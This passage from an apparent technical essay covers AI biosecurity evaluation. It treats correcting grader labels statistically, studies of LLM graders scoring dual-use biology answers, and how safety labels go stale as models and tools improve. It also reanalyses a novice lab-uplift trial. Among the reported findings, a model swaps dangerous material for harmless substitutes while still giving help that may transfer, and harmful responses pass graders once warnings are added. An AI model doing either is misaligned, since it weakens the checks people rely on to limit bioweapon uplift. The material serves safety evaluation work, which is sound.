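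A related mistake is to assume that the share of correct flags in a test set will hold in traffic with a different mix of harmful and safe responses. About 97% of the flags from the grader in the first column would be correct in a set where half the responses are harmful, but 41% are correct in traffic where 2.4% are harmful. Sensitivity and specificity can still carry over from an enriched test set if its harmful responses are similar to those in the traffic and its safe responses are too.

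### Combining many grader labels with a few expert labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates an average without requiring separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. The grader labels all *N* responses, experts label a random sample of *n* of them, and the difference between the two on the sample provides the correction:

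estimate = average of *g* over all *N* + average of (*y* − *g*) over the *n* in the sample

Here *g* is the grader's label and *y* is the expert's, with 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. Suppose the grader flags 5% of 100,000 responses, and experts label a random 1,000 of them. The experts find 24 harmful responses. The grader flagged 20 of those and missed 4, and it also flagged 30 safe responses. The correction is (4 − 30) / 1,000, or −2.6 percentage points, so the estimated share of harmful responses is 2.4%.

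The experts' sample alone also gives 2.4%, so adding the grader's labels can help only by reducing the margin of error. With a grader this inaccurate, the basic formula increases the 95% margin from about 0.95 to about 1.14 percentage points, because the false alarms add more noise than the extra data removes.

A later version solves this by multiplying the grader's labels by a factor λ in both parts of the formula:

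estimate = λ × average of *g* over all *N* + average of (*y* − λ*g*) over the *n* in the sample

The best value of λ depends on how closely the grader's labels match the experts'. Here it is about 0.39, which reduces the margin to 0.79 points. Without the grader, experts would need to label about 1,460 responses to reach the same margin. A more accurate grader would save more expert time. If it had 95% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, the 1,000 expert labels would give the same margin as about 4,300 without the grader.

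The method can correct averages, because errors in opposite directions can be added up and subtracted, but it can't correct single labels. In the example, the developer learns that about 60% of the flags are wrong but not which ones, so each flagged response keeps its label. A developer can use the corrected figure to compare two models or decide whether a topic needs attention. The developer still needs a better grader or an expert to decide whether to withhold a particular response.

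A correction estimated across all biology responses may be wrong for cell culture, because the grader may make different mistakes there, so each topic needs enough expert labels of its own. The experts' sample also has to come from the set of responses being assessed, since a sample from an older model would carry over the grader's error rates on that model's responses.

### Tests of graders in biology

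*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee et al., 2025) reports a study at the research organization RAND that tested whether a model could replace biologists in scoring laboratory instructions. The researchers had 11 models answer questions and write protocols for common techniques, then scored the answers with an "autograder", a general model with a rubric. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest. In preliminary checks, the autograder matched human experts at applying the rubrics, but the researchers say firm conclusions require a more rigorous study of its accuracy.

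*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, used 48 responses from the earlier project. Three doctoral-level biologists had scored each response against a list of 1 to 22 items. The table shows each grader's average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale, so 0.12 would be 1.2 points on a ten-point scale.

| Grader | Whole rubric in one request | One item per request |
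|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| People without biology expertise | 0.187 | – |

GPT-4.1 came closest to the experts. But after controlling for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues found that its error was only 1.5 percentage points lower than that of the three non-experts, a difference that was not statistically significant. The non-experts were research assistants who had taken at most introductory college biology and weren't allowed to look anything up. Since they did nearly as well as the best model, most of the knowledge needed for grading probably came from the rubric. The result supports using a model to match answers to a detailed list, but it is weak evidence that a model could judge a procedure for which nobody has written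 one.

All 48 responses also came from Mistral-7B, a small model much weaker than those a developer would now need to grade. Its mistakes may be easier to spot, so a grader that does well on its responses could still do badly on a newer model's.

Mahato tested graders more severely. He wrote down his pass marks before collecting any judgments, then gave pairs of responses to three models. In many pairs, the two responses differed only by a sentence related to one criterion, such as exact settings or troubleshooting. The graders scored ten criteria for each response in a single request, and the score for the relevant criterion had to move in the right direction. All three failed, first in an initial audit and then on 7,200 judgments of responses that neither he nor the graders had used before:

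| | Right direction | Right direction, worst criterion | Verdict reversed when the responses swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | at least 90% | at least 80% | at most 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.4% | 21.8% | 20.1% |
| o4-mini | 40.6% | 10.3% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 14.2% |

Some of the 7,200 judgments were made by other methods, which could not turn a grader's fail into a pass. The graders seldom chose the wrong response. In the initial audit, they mostly gave both responses the same score. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared responses that differed by one operational sentence, it gave both the same operational scores 92% of the time.

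The graders did much better when asked about one criterion at a time. When they only had to say whether one response contained more, less or the same amount of a named property, they agreed with the expected answer in 79% to 93% of cases. In another experiment, with 8,640 judgments, Mahato varied the parts of the request separately. Replacing numerical scores with ordered choices raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when graders judged all criteria together, and by 16.0 points when they judged one at a time.

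This seems to conflict with the RAND results, where the two largest models did slightly worse with one item per request, but the studies measured different things. Dev and colleagues measured only the total, which can be close to the experts' total even if the grader overlooks one sentence. For harm labels, whether a procedure works may depend on one sentence, so Mahato's measure is more relevant when a developer needs to catch small differences.

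After the initial audit, Mahato discovered that his analysis code compared overall scores instead of scores for the relevant criterion. Correcting this raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 45.1% to 58.2%, still below the 90% pass mark he had fixed in advance. He also calculated how accurate a vote among the three graders would have been. The vote was right 96.3% of the time when it produced a clear answer, but only 71.4% of the time when unresolved pairs were counted. A developer who drops the cases a grader can't settle will overestimate its accuracy in the same way.

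Mahato chose strict pass marks without a particular use in mind, so a grader that fails them could still be useful. The test sentences were also artificial. To avoid hazardous content, they contained placeholders, for example an instruction to set an unnamed setting to an unnamed value. A grader could reasonably decide that such an instruction adds nothing a person could use. Mahato says the results don't show that the models can't judge real content.

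### Graders that score style

A grader that credits a response for exact settings when it contains placeholders instead of actual values is reacting to the form of the sentence. Mahato's test of operational detail requires no biological knowledge, so a grader could pass it and still be unable to tell a correct procedure from a plausible wrong one.

For example, a grader that can't detect that fifteen hours of rising ruins the dough will give the flawed sourdough plan the same score as the correct one. The score then reflects how much the text looks like good instructions.

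Real graders do this. Errors got past both Farrow and colleagues' medical rubrics and the overall-rating judges in the SciHazard tests. When Li and colleagues added safety warnings to harmful responses without changing the harmful content, scores from StrongReject, an established grading method, fell by 54%. A developer using StrongReject could conclude that a model had become safer when it had only learned to add warnings.

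A grader that scores style also hides improvement in the model. Suppose a grader flags the 500 responses in every 10,000 that look like complete procedures, and 207 of the older model's are correct and would help someone. If a newer model writes the same number of procedures but gets 400 right, the flag rate doesn't change, and neither does the corrected total if the developer keeps using the old specificity. That specificity no longer applies, because the safe responses that the grader flagged were mostly failed attempts at harmful ones, and the newer model fails less often. To detect this, a developer should report the grader's results on detailed but wrong procedures separately from those on ordinary safe responses.

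### Whether a stronger grader would solve the problem

A stronger model usually has more knowledge of the subject, and this does help. When graders had the whole rubric in one request, GPT-4.1 was closer to RAND's biologists than the smaller models were. But Li and colleagues found that the method of grading mattered at least as much. They had the same models rate executability directly and with SciHazard's checklist, which draws on retrieved sources. The table gives the agreement with experts, where 1 is perfect and larger disagreements count more heavily:

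| Grader | Rating directly | With a checklist and search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.296 | 0.541 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.486 | 0.742 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.548 | 0.764 |

With the checklist, GPT-4o mini did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro did without it, and Qwen3.5, a fairly small open-weight model, did much better. The best result is still below the experts' average agreement with each other (0.820). Looking up the right values means the grader has to know less, but it only works if the sources contain those values. Sources are less likely to contain them for procedures that few people have written about, where a model's help may also matter most.

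Mahato's results also count against relying on a grader's strength alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released after the other two graders, had the lowest accuracy when it scored everything together. When he asked it to find the changed sentence before comparing the responses, its comparisons matched the expected answer 97.5% of the time, so its low accuracy came from the scoring request rather than a lack of ability.

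Another difficulty is that the graded model keeps improving too. A grader that shares a false belief with the graded model will mark the error as correct. For example, a grader from the same generation as the laboratory trial's models could easily have approved their wrong cloning sequences. For the planned scoring of delivered answers, Mahato excluded any grader from the same family as the model that wrote them. This should reduce shared errors but won't remove mistakes common to many models.

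None of these comparisons included a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, so current graders may do considerably better. A developer can test this with little effort by changing one critical value in each of a set of correct instructions for harmless tasks and measuring how often the grader lowers its score. The test should also include some instructions written by the model whose responses need labels, with its own mistakes left in, because planted errors may be easier to find. Where software can check an answer, such as whether a set of DNA fragments would join into the intended sequence, the developer should use that check instead of the grader's score.

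## Which labels a newer model makes wrong

A response label describes a fixed text, which a new model doesn't change. Suppose again that we wanted to keep beginners from making sourdough, and that an older model told someone to let the dough rise for fifteen hours. That advice still ruins the loaf, so an expert who labeled it harmless is still right.

A prompt label covers every answer a model might give. If a developer labeled "How long should my dough rise?" as safe because the model always answered incorrectly, the label becomes wrong when a newer model correctly replies "about five hours at 25 °C". A rule such as "this model's answers about bread are harmless" also describes only one model and may not hold for the next.

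So developers can mostly keep their old labeled responses, but should check the labels and rules that depend on what a model would now write. What a model writes depends on its safeguards as well as its version. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of one OpenAI model with different safeguard settings. An early variant with the separate biology classifiers switched off refused 2.1% of a set of high-risk requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, also without those classifiers, that refused every request. Developers should therefore specify which safeguard settings a rule about a model's answers applies to.

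Old labels can become wrong in three ways: the new model gets things right that the old one got wrong, an old rubric or grader scores the new answers incorrectly, or users get tools that let them fill in what an old answer left out.

### Correct answers where the old model made mistakes

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the models often recommended the wrong DNA fragments for cloning. A developer who read those transcripts could reasonably have labeled prompts about choosing fragments as safe to answer. Once a newer model chooses correctly, that label is too lenient. Labels that become wrong because the model has changed will usually be too lenient, since newer models make fewer mistakes on most subjects.

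Findings about what models can't do tend to go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 22 of the effects had largely disappeared (a fifth or less of the original effect remained), and another 17 had weakened. Most of the 22 were failures of capability, such as inventing citations or abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. A label that assumes the model will get something wrong relies on the same kind of finding. But Queen and Zou fitted trends across many models, and an effect that has disappeared overall can still be strong in one of them. A developer therefore has to check its own model.

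Some prompts are more likely to be affected than others. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory to study what models can do now that they couldn't do before. This method estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model from the same set of results. In its simplest form:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

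Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. Suppose ability rises from 0 to 2 between an old model and a new one:

| Difficulty of the question | Old model correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 95% | 99% |
| 1 (hard) | 27% | 73% |
| 5 (very hard) | 1% | 5% |

A newer model is most likely to make labels wrong on prompts of medium difficulty. Labels on easy prompts should already assume a correct answer, and very hard prompts are still mostly beyond the new model. Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer give useful information about models, and that recent gains came mainly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks. The prompts where models have improved most may therefore also be the ones where a wrong label matters most.

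A single number for ability is a simplification, however. According to SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test and slightly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge. A developer who assumed that every answer had improved would relabel some prompts unnecessarily.

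### Old rubrics and graders applied to new answers

Suppose the rubric from the sourdough trial requires a rising time suited to the kitchen's temperature and a sign to look for in the dough. An older model could help only by giving both. A newer one might ask for a photograph every hour and then reply "Bake it now". This exchange could help a beginner more than any written schedule, but it contains neither item, so it scores low on the rubric. The resulting label is too lenient, even though the rubric worked well on the answers it was based on.

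SecureBio saw a new kind of answer that could cause the same problem. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous material in a request with something harmless and then continued to help. SecureBio cautions that this help could still apply to the dangerous version. A grader that looks for dangerous material in the response would probably label the answer safe, while one that checks only whether the model refused would count it as a failure. Neither would measure how much of the help applies to the dangerous version.

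Errors from this route can also make labels too strict. A grader trained when only dangerous answers contained a lot of technical detail may flag a newer model's detailed answers to harmless questions. Self-preference could have the same effect, because a grader that overrates the correctness of text resembling its own will give some failed procedures a high harm score. Only three of Queen and Zou's 50 findings had become stronger in newer models, and this self-preference was one of them. Three of their ten findings about models as judges and raters persisted or grew stronger. Replacing an old grader with a newer model therefore won't necessarily remove its biases, even if the newer model knows the subject better.

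### Partial answers that users can now finish

The third route can make a label wrong even when the text it describes hasn't changed. The vague sourdough response from the rubric example gave usable detail only for the baking, where few beginners fail, so an expert could reasonably label it harmless. If the same beginners later get a cheap device that shows when the dough has finished rising, the old response plus the device may be enough for a good loaf. Errors from this route make old "safe" labels too lenient.

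Laboratory automation is a real example. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on biological tasks, and in one part of the work a model wrote scripts for a liquid-handling robot. It reports that all three physical runs assembled the intended DNA, which sequencing confirmed. The model's first scripts often contained programming errors, but it fixed them in one attempt when it saw the error message. Someone with such a robot needs less skill at moving small volumes of liquid by hand, so advice that was of little use to them before could become useful. Three runs of one procedure don't show how well this works in general, and a beginner would still need the robot.

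Tools also take time to appear. METR points out that other companies may take months to build products that make a model more useful. Hong and colleagues mention specialized biology software that came out after their trial and makes fewer errors in sequence analysis. A label based on what people could do with a response in its first week may therefore be too lenient a year later, even if the developer has released nothing new.

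For this route, the developer has to ask whether the old response still adds anything. It would add nothing if the device could guide a beginner through the whole recipe, and the label would then depend on what people can get elsewhere.

### How the routes apply to different labels

The table shows what each route does to the most common types of label.

| Label | New model corrects old mistakes | Old rubric or grader misjudges new answers | Users have better tools |
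|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's label on an old response | Stays right | Stays right | "Safe" may become too lenient |
| Grader's label on a new response | Stays right if the grader recognizes correct answers | May be wrong in either direction | "Safe" may be too lenient if the rubric assumes old tools |
| Prompt label: answer | May become too lenient | May be wrong if the developer used grader scores to set it | May become too lenient |
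| Prompt label: refuse | Usually stays right | May be too strict if the developer used grader scores to set it | Usually stays right |
| Rule that a model's answers on a topic are harmless | Most likely to become too lenient | The grader may hide the change | May become too lenient |

A "refuse" label can become too strict if the newer model is better at giving a useful answer without operational detail, which is the kind of partial answer OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards. This is a reason to reconsider old "refuse" labels too, but most of the misuse risk comes from old labels that permit an answer.

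A grader that scores style can also give a new model's correct answers the same score as the old model's wrong ones, so the improvement goes unnoticed.

### The reanalysis of the cloning task

The best evidence about the first route comes from the laboratory trial itself. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reconstructed participants' timelines and analyzed their conversations with the models to find out why people with models had done no better than people without them (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

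Rodriguez and colleagues began with the part of the cloning task that people did entirely on a computer. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose which of 17 DNA fragments would join into two target products, and a suitable method for joining them. The researchers chose this step because nobody could succeed without getting it right, a model with enough context should be able to help, and participants' notebooks showed what they had done.

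The original results suggested that choosing fragments was not much of an obstacle. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 people, about 21% of the 56, went on to make both products, so most people seemed to have failed because they lacked practical skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, of which the correct ones were only some. The notebooks showed that a large number then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recounted, using the fragments each person had used in their last attempt:

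| Stage | People with models | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right fragments | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a method that would work | 29 | 88% |
| Made both correct products | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 people used an approach in their last attempt that could have succeeded, about half as many as the original count implied. Of these, 12 (41%) succeeded in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may partly explain the low uplift, but acknowledge that people who used the wrong fragments might have failed later anyway.

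The recount also affects how to read Hong and colleagues' finding that people in both groups requested correct materials at similar rates. Someone who requested half the fragment bank could count as correct. For a rubric based on steps like these, the materials a person used are a better measure than the ones they requested.

Some of the 27 people who used the wrong fragments may not have been following bad advice. They may have left the sequences out of their prompts, ignored a correct answer or never asked. Still, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Mistakes like these are hard for a beginner to notice.

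Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes. In their illustration, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong fragments and the wrong method, while a 2026 model recommends the right ones, and a chart shows the advice becoming more accurate over the same period. This is an example of the first route. If a developer had used the 2025 transcripts to label prompts about choosing fragments, those labels would now be too lenient.

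They also found that the 2025 models coped much less well with poor prompts. Hong and colleagues had suggested that participants struggled to get accurate answers partly because of how they used the models. If newer models can work out what a vague question needs, some of that difficulty disappears without the user learning anything. Labels on badly worded prompts are therefore especially doubtful, because the older model may have answered badly due to the wording but answered well when an expert asked the same question.

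### How much correct advice might have changed the result

A rough calculation shows what these mistakes might have cost. Suppose all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice about the fragments and the method. If they had then succeeded in the laboratory at the same rate as the 29, about 25 would have finished:

60 × 12/29 = 24.8

That is 32% of the group's 77 people, compared with the 16% who actually finished. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people (18%) finished, so the risk ratio for cloning would have risen from 0.85 to about 1.75.

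The two ratios would lead to different labels under a plausible threshold. A developer who withholds help above a ratio of 1.5 would allow answers about cloning based on the trial's result, but withhold them based on the projection.

The projection is probably too high because the 29 people were not a random sample of the 60. They chose the right fragments despite frequent bad advice, so they may have been more careful, better at checking the models' answers or more knowledgeable about biology, any of which could also help in the laboratory. In cell culture, people who did better on the trial's reasoning test were more likely to succeed, with or without a model. The other 31 might have done worse than these 29 even with perfect advice.

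Using the last attempt could also exaggerate the success rate. Someone might have chosen the right fragments, failed in the laboratory and then switched to the wrong ones because they thought their choice had been the problem. The recount would put this person among the 27 who used the wrong fragments, although they first failed for lack of practical skill. Each such case removes a failure from the 29 and raises the apparent success rate.

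The result depends on how well the other 31 people would have done:

| Success rate of the other 31 | People who finish | Share of the group | Risk ratio against internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41%, the same as the 29 | 25 | 32% | 1.75 |
| 30% | 21 | 28% | 1.50 |
| 20% | 18 | 24% | 1.28 |
| 7% | 14 | 18% | 1.00 |
| 0% | 12 | 16% | 0.85 |

If at least 7% of them had succeeded, the model group would have caught up with the internet group. A ratio of 1.5 would have required about 30% to succeed, which is not much lower than the 41% success rate among the 29. Chance alone makes that 41% very uncertain, because 12 successes in 29 are consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 59%.

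The projection may also be too low. It assumes that only the same 60 people would have requested materials. Two of the other 17 left the study within 48 hours, but clearer advice might have persuaded some of the remaining 15 to start. People who had the right fragments from the beginning would also have had more time to try again. And the projection keeps the laboratory success rate at 41%, although a newer model might give better advice after a failed attempt.

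We don't know whether these effects would outweigh the selection among the 29. The calculation shows that correct advice could plausibly have produced substantial uplift on cloning, but it doesn't estimate what would happen with a 2026 model or show that the 2025 models made people worse at choosing fragments. Testing the latter would require recounting the internet group's choices in the same way, since those participants had to solve the same puzzle without a model.

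A fairly small experiment could replace the most doubtful assumption with a measurement. Researchers could give 60 novices the right fragments and method at the start and count how many made both products. Selection among people who had solved the puzzle would no longer affect the result. A result near 41% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

### The case that hands-on skill is still the barrier

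If most beginners fail because they lack practical skill, better answers will change few outcomes, and many old "safe" labels will remain right. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, makes a version of this argument in the Hindustan Times article. In his view, part of the difficulty is moving from theory to practice. A scientist has to know what went wrong in a failed experiment and how to fix it next time, which a textbook alone can't teach. This is usually called tacit knowledge, the skills and judgment that people acquire through experience and find hard to write down.

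The trial offers some support. Of the 29 people with the right fragments and a workable method, 17 (59%) failed in the laboratory, compared with 45% of those who reached the earlier stage of choosing fragments and failed there. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may teach sterile technique and the visual assessment of cells better than text. They note that their cloning task was simpler than real cloning, so practical obstacles outside the trial could be greater.

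Good scores on written questions also haven't reliably led to success in the laboratory. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025. The trial's participants had o3 but still didn't do significantly better than the internet group. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 21.6% for experts, but that score alone doesn't show that a beginner could now use its advice.

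### SecureBio's reply

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They arrange these by how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as handling small volumes | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
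| Recognizing common problems | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues agree that the need for expert judgment is a real barrier for beginners. But they claim that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic skills, which are well documented, can be learned in weeks and often leave room for error. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems.

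Those figures are weak evidence about people working alone, since most students have teachers and equipment. The trial is better evidence because its participants had no human guidance. Its results are mixed, but those on basic skills support SecureBio's view. Even with only the internet, most people passed the liquid-handling task and most succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Success was much rarer on the other three tasks, probably partly for lack of time, since people couldn't begin RNA quantification until the 23rd of 39 sessions.

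Across the two groups, 40 people reached the cloning milestone, and each had made at least one correct or nearly correct product. So a fair number of beginners could do that laboratory work at least once.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Imperiale's example, working out why an experiment failed, could belong to either of two rows in the table, depending on the failure. A beginner may learn to recognize a common failure in weeks, and a model may be able to identify it from a description or photograph. If nobody has documented the failure, the beginner may need years of experience that no model's advice can quickly replace. The main question is how often dangerous procedures produce undocumented failures. We can't estimate this from the trial because its tasks were established procedures with harmless materials.

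The reanalysis doesn't settle the dispute either. Wrong fragments stopped 27 of the 60 people who got started, and the wrong method stopped another 4, so bad choices on a computer accounted for more failures than the laboratory work that followed. But the people who failed early never got to show whether they could do that work. Both barriers were probably large, and newer models seem to have lowered one of them.

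Labels on prompts about design and sequence analysis are the most likely to be out of date, because a correct answer can complete that step without any practical skill. Labels on prompts about how to hold a pipette are less likely to be, because a slightly better written answer may change little. Labels on prompts about failed experiments fall in between, and resolving the dispute would help most with these.

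### The limits of replay

Replay means giving the prompts recorded in an old trial to a newer model and scoring its answers. It is much cheaper than a new trial and works well when one prompt contains the whole task. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou later sent the same prompts to recent models, which rarely invented citations. The new result was directly comparable with the old one because each prompt led to one answer that they could check.

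A conversation with a beginner is different, because each answer influences the next question. In the sourdough trial, a beginner might have asked how long to let the dough rise, and the model might have recommended fifteen hours. The next day, the beginner might have asked whether the oven was too cold, because the loaf came out flat. A newer model answers the first question correctly, so with its advice this beginner would probably have baked a good loaf and never asked about the oven. Scoring the newer model on the second question measures how well it handles a problem that its own advice would have prevented.

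Researchers can replay the second question in two ways, and neither solves the problem. Keeping the old conversation usefully tests whether the newer model corrects the wrong advice, but that conversation would not have happened with the newer model. If the researchers replace the old answer with the new one, the beginner's next message no longer fits, because it describes a loaf made with the old instructions.

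The gap grows as the conversation gets longer. Suppose each better answer has a one-in-ten chance of changing the user's next question. The recorded conversation would then have about a 10% chance (0.9 to the power of 22) of still matching after 23 prompts, the average number that participants in the laboratory trial sent in a day. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, but the trial lasted eight weeks, so a lower rate could also produce a large gap. Results from the first prompt on each topic are much more informative than results from later ones, so researchers should report them separately.

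Replay can make a newer model look less helpful than it is. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark that gives models one fixed request at a time, acknowledges that scientists often work with a model over several turns. In practice, the model could ask what materials are available and revise its plan after a failed experiment. Replay prevents both because the recorded user can't respond to anything new. *ABC-Bench* shows that feedback can matter. Its robot scripts succeeded more often in the real runs, where the model saw its programming errors, than in simulation, where it didn't always check its own work.

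A replay can also make a newer model look more helpful than it is. A correct list of fragments gets full marks in a replay, but a beginner might misread it, distrust it or follow a different answer from another model. Over the eight weeks of the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with models became less confident that the models had helped them, and some might have ignored good advice by the end. A replay doesn't show whether they would have carried out the instructions successfully.

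Correcting one mistake may reveal another. The simulator in *BenchBench-Cloning* reports only the first error that stops a design from working, so its results don't show whether the later steps would have succeeded. The same problem applies to the 27 people who used the wrong fragments. A replay might show that a 2026 model would have given each of them the right answer, but their notebooks contain no attempt with the right fragments, so they don't show what would have happened next.

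Replay therefore can't settle the dispute over hands-on skill. It can show that a model's advice has improved, which both sides could accept, but they disagree about what beginners would do with that advice. An experiment with new participants could measure this, because they would ask questions in response to the new model's answers and do the hands-on work themselves.

Replay is most useful for finding prompts whose labels need another look. If the old model answered incorrectly and the newer model answers correctly, a "safe" label on that prompt no longer has the support it had. If both answers are wrong, the label has passed one test, but a user might still have reached the right answer by asking the newer model a follow-up question.

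## When the alternatives to the model change

A label can also go out of date when the model hasn't changed. Uplift depends partly on what people can do without the model, using search engines, rival models and anything else that is easy to get. If those get better, the same answers from the model provide less uplift.

### A falling ratio with rising success

In the sourdough trial, 60% of beginners succeeded with the model and 40% without it, a risk ratio of 1.5. Suppose researchers repeat the trial two years later with the same model and similar beginners, but search engines have become much better at answering baking questions. Beginners without the model now succeed 55% of the time. People with the model can use the better search too, so their rate rises to 66%.

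| | Without the model | With the model | Risk ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points |
| Repeat | 55% | 66% | 1.2 | 11 points |

More beginners succeed in both groups, but the ratio has fallen. The ratio falls whenever the comparison group's rate grows by a larger proportion than the model group's. Here the comparison group's rate grew by 37.5% and the model group's by 10%, which multiplies the ratio by 1.10 / 1.375, or 0.8.

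A developer who withholds help above a ratio of 1.25 would refuse after the first trial and answer after the repeat. If bread were dangerous, the developer would be relaxing the label just as more people had learned to bake. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a label can only affect what refusing prevents, and that has fallen from 20 loaves per 100 beginners to 11. But a falling ratio doesn't show that the world has become safer or the model less capable.

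The ratio also can't exceed 1 divided by the comparison group's success rate, because no group's success rate can exceed 100%. Once more than half of the comparison group succeeds, no model can reach a ratio of 2, however good its advice is.

### Anthropic's successive trials

Anthropic has run uplift trials on several generations of its models and describes the trials in system cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's testing. Participants write plans or protocols instead of doing laboratory work, and the uplift ratio compares average scores, not success rates.

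For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. In the trials Anthropic reports for Opus 4.5, people with doctoral-level expertise instead wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic used a similar task for Claude Mythos Preview, with biologists who had no background in weapons or defense.

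| Model | Task | Time allowed | With the model | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Acquisition plan | Up to 2 days | 42% | 25% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Acquisition plan | Up to 2 days | 63% | 25% | 2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Virus protocol | 2 days | 50% | 27% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Virus protocol | 16 hours over 4 days | 67% | 34% | 1.97 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Virus protocol | 16 hours over 3 days | 64% | 37% | 1.73 |

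The control scores of 27% and 34% come from dividing the published scores by the published ratios, and the ratio of 1.73 comes from dividing 0.64 by 0.37.

Opus 4 appears twice in the last column, with ratios of 2.53 and 1.82, and only the task, the participants and the scoring changed between the two. That gap is larger than any gap between the three models on the virus protocol, so the column is not good evidence that uplift rose and then fell.

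The control group in the Opus 4.5 trial scored higher than the one in the Opus 4 trial, which Anthropic attributes to the extra time. Anthropic therefore compares each model with the control group from the same trial. This is the right choice, since the people with Opus 4.5 also had more time, but the choice of control group can affect whether a model crosses a fixed threshold. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, but the same score would have given 2.44 against the earlier control group.

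Anthropic's analysis had set the threshold for significant additional risk at a ratio of 5 or a "raw uplift" of 0.8. In the acquisition trial, the control group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would have reached a ratio of only 4.

Chance could explain the drop for Mythos Preview, because its control group had only six people, compared with 12 who used the model. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, the control average would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. That uncertainty alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.4, a range that includes all three results for the virus protocol.

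Graders also counted critical failures, errors that would each ruin the whole procedure, out of a possible 18. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5, so the newer model seems to have helped people avoid more critical failures even though the ratio fell. An average of 4.3 would have met the mark Anthropic set for Opus 4.5, fewer than 4.5 failures, but Anthropic had since tightened the mark to fewer than 1.8.

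Anthropic's stated baseline is different. In both cards, it defines uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much less capable. A control group in 2026 uses the internet of 2026, so a trial run that year cannot reproduce the 2023 baseline.

More recent cards rely less on control groups. For Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic had five teams of three write biological scenarios, while a separate chemistry trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. In an exercise on protecting crops, graders estimated, on average, that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken 72.5 working days without AI tools. For Mythos 5.1, in September, Anthropic asked experts to rate uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Such ratings are easy to collect, but each expert has to imagine the control condition,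 which changes as simple web searches get more helpful every year.

### What people can use instead

Search engines are the alternative that people are most likely to use without thinking about it. In 2025, Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries in search results to keep AI out of their control group. Without such a block, people who search the web may get a model's answer without wanting one. Anthropic says it chose the internet as its control because it is the most easily accessible alternative to AI. By the same reasoning, a control group today should see the AI summaries.

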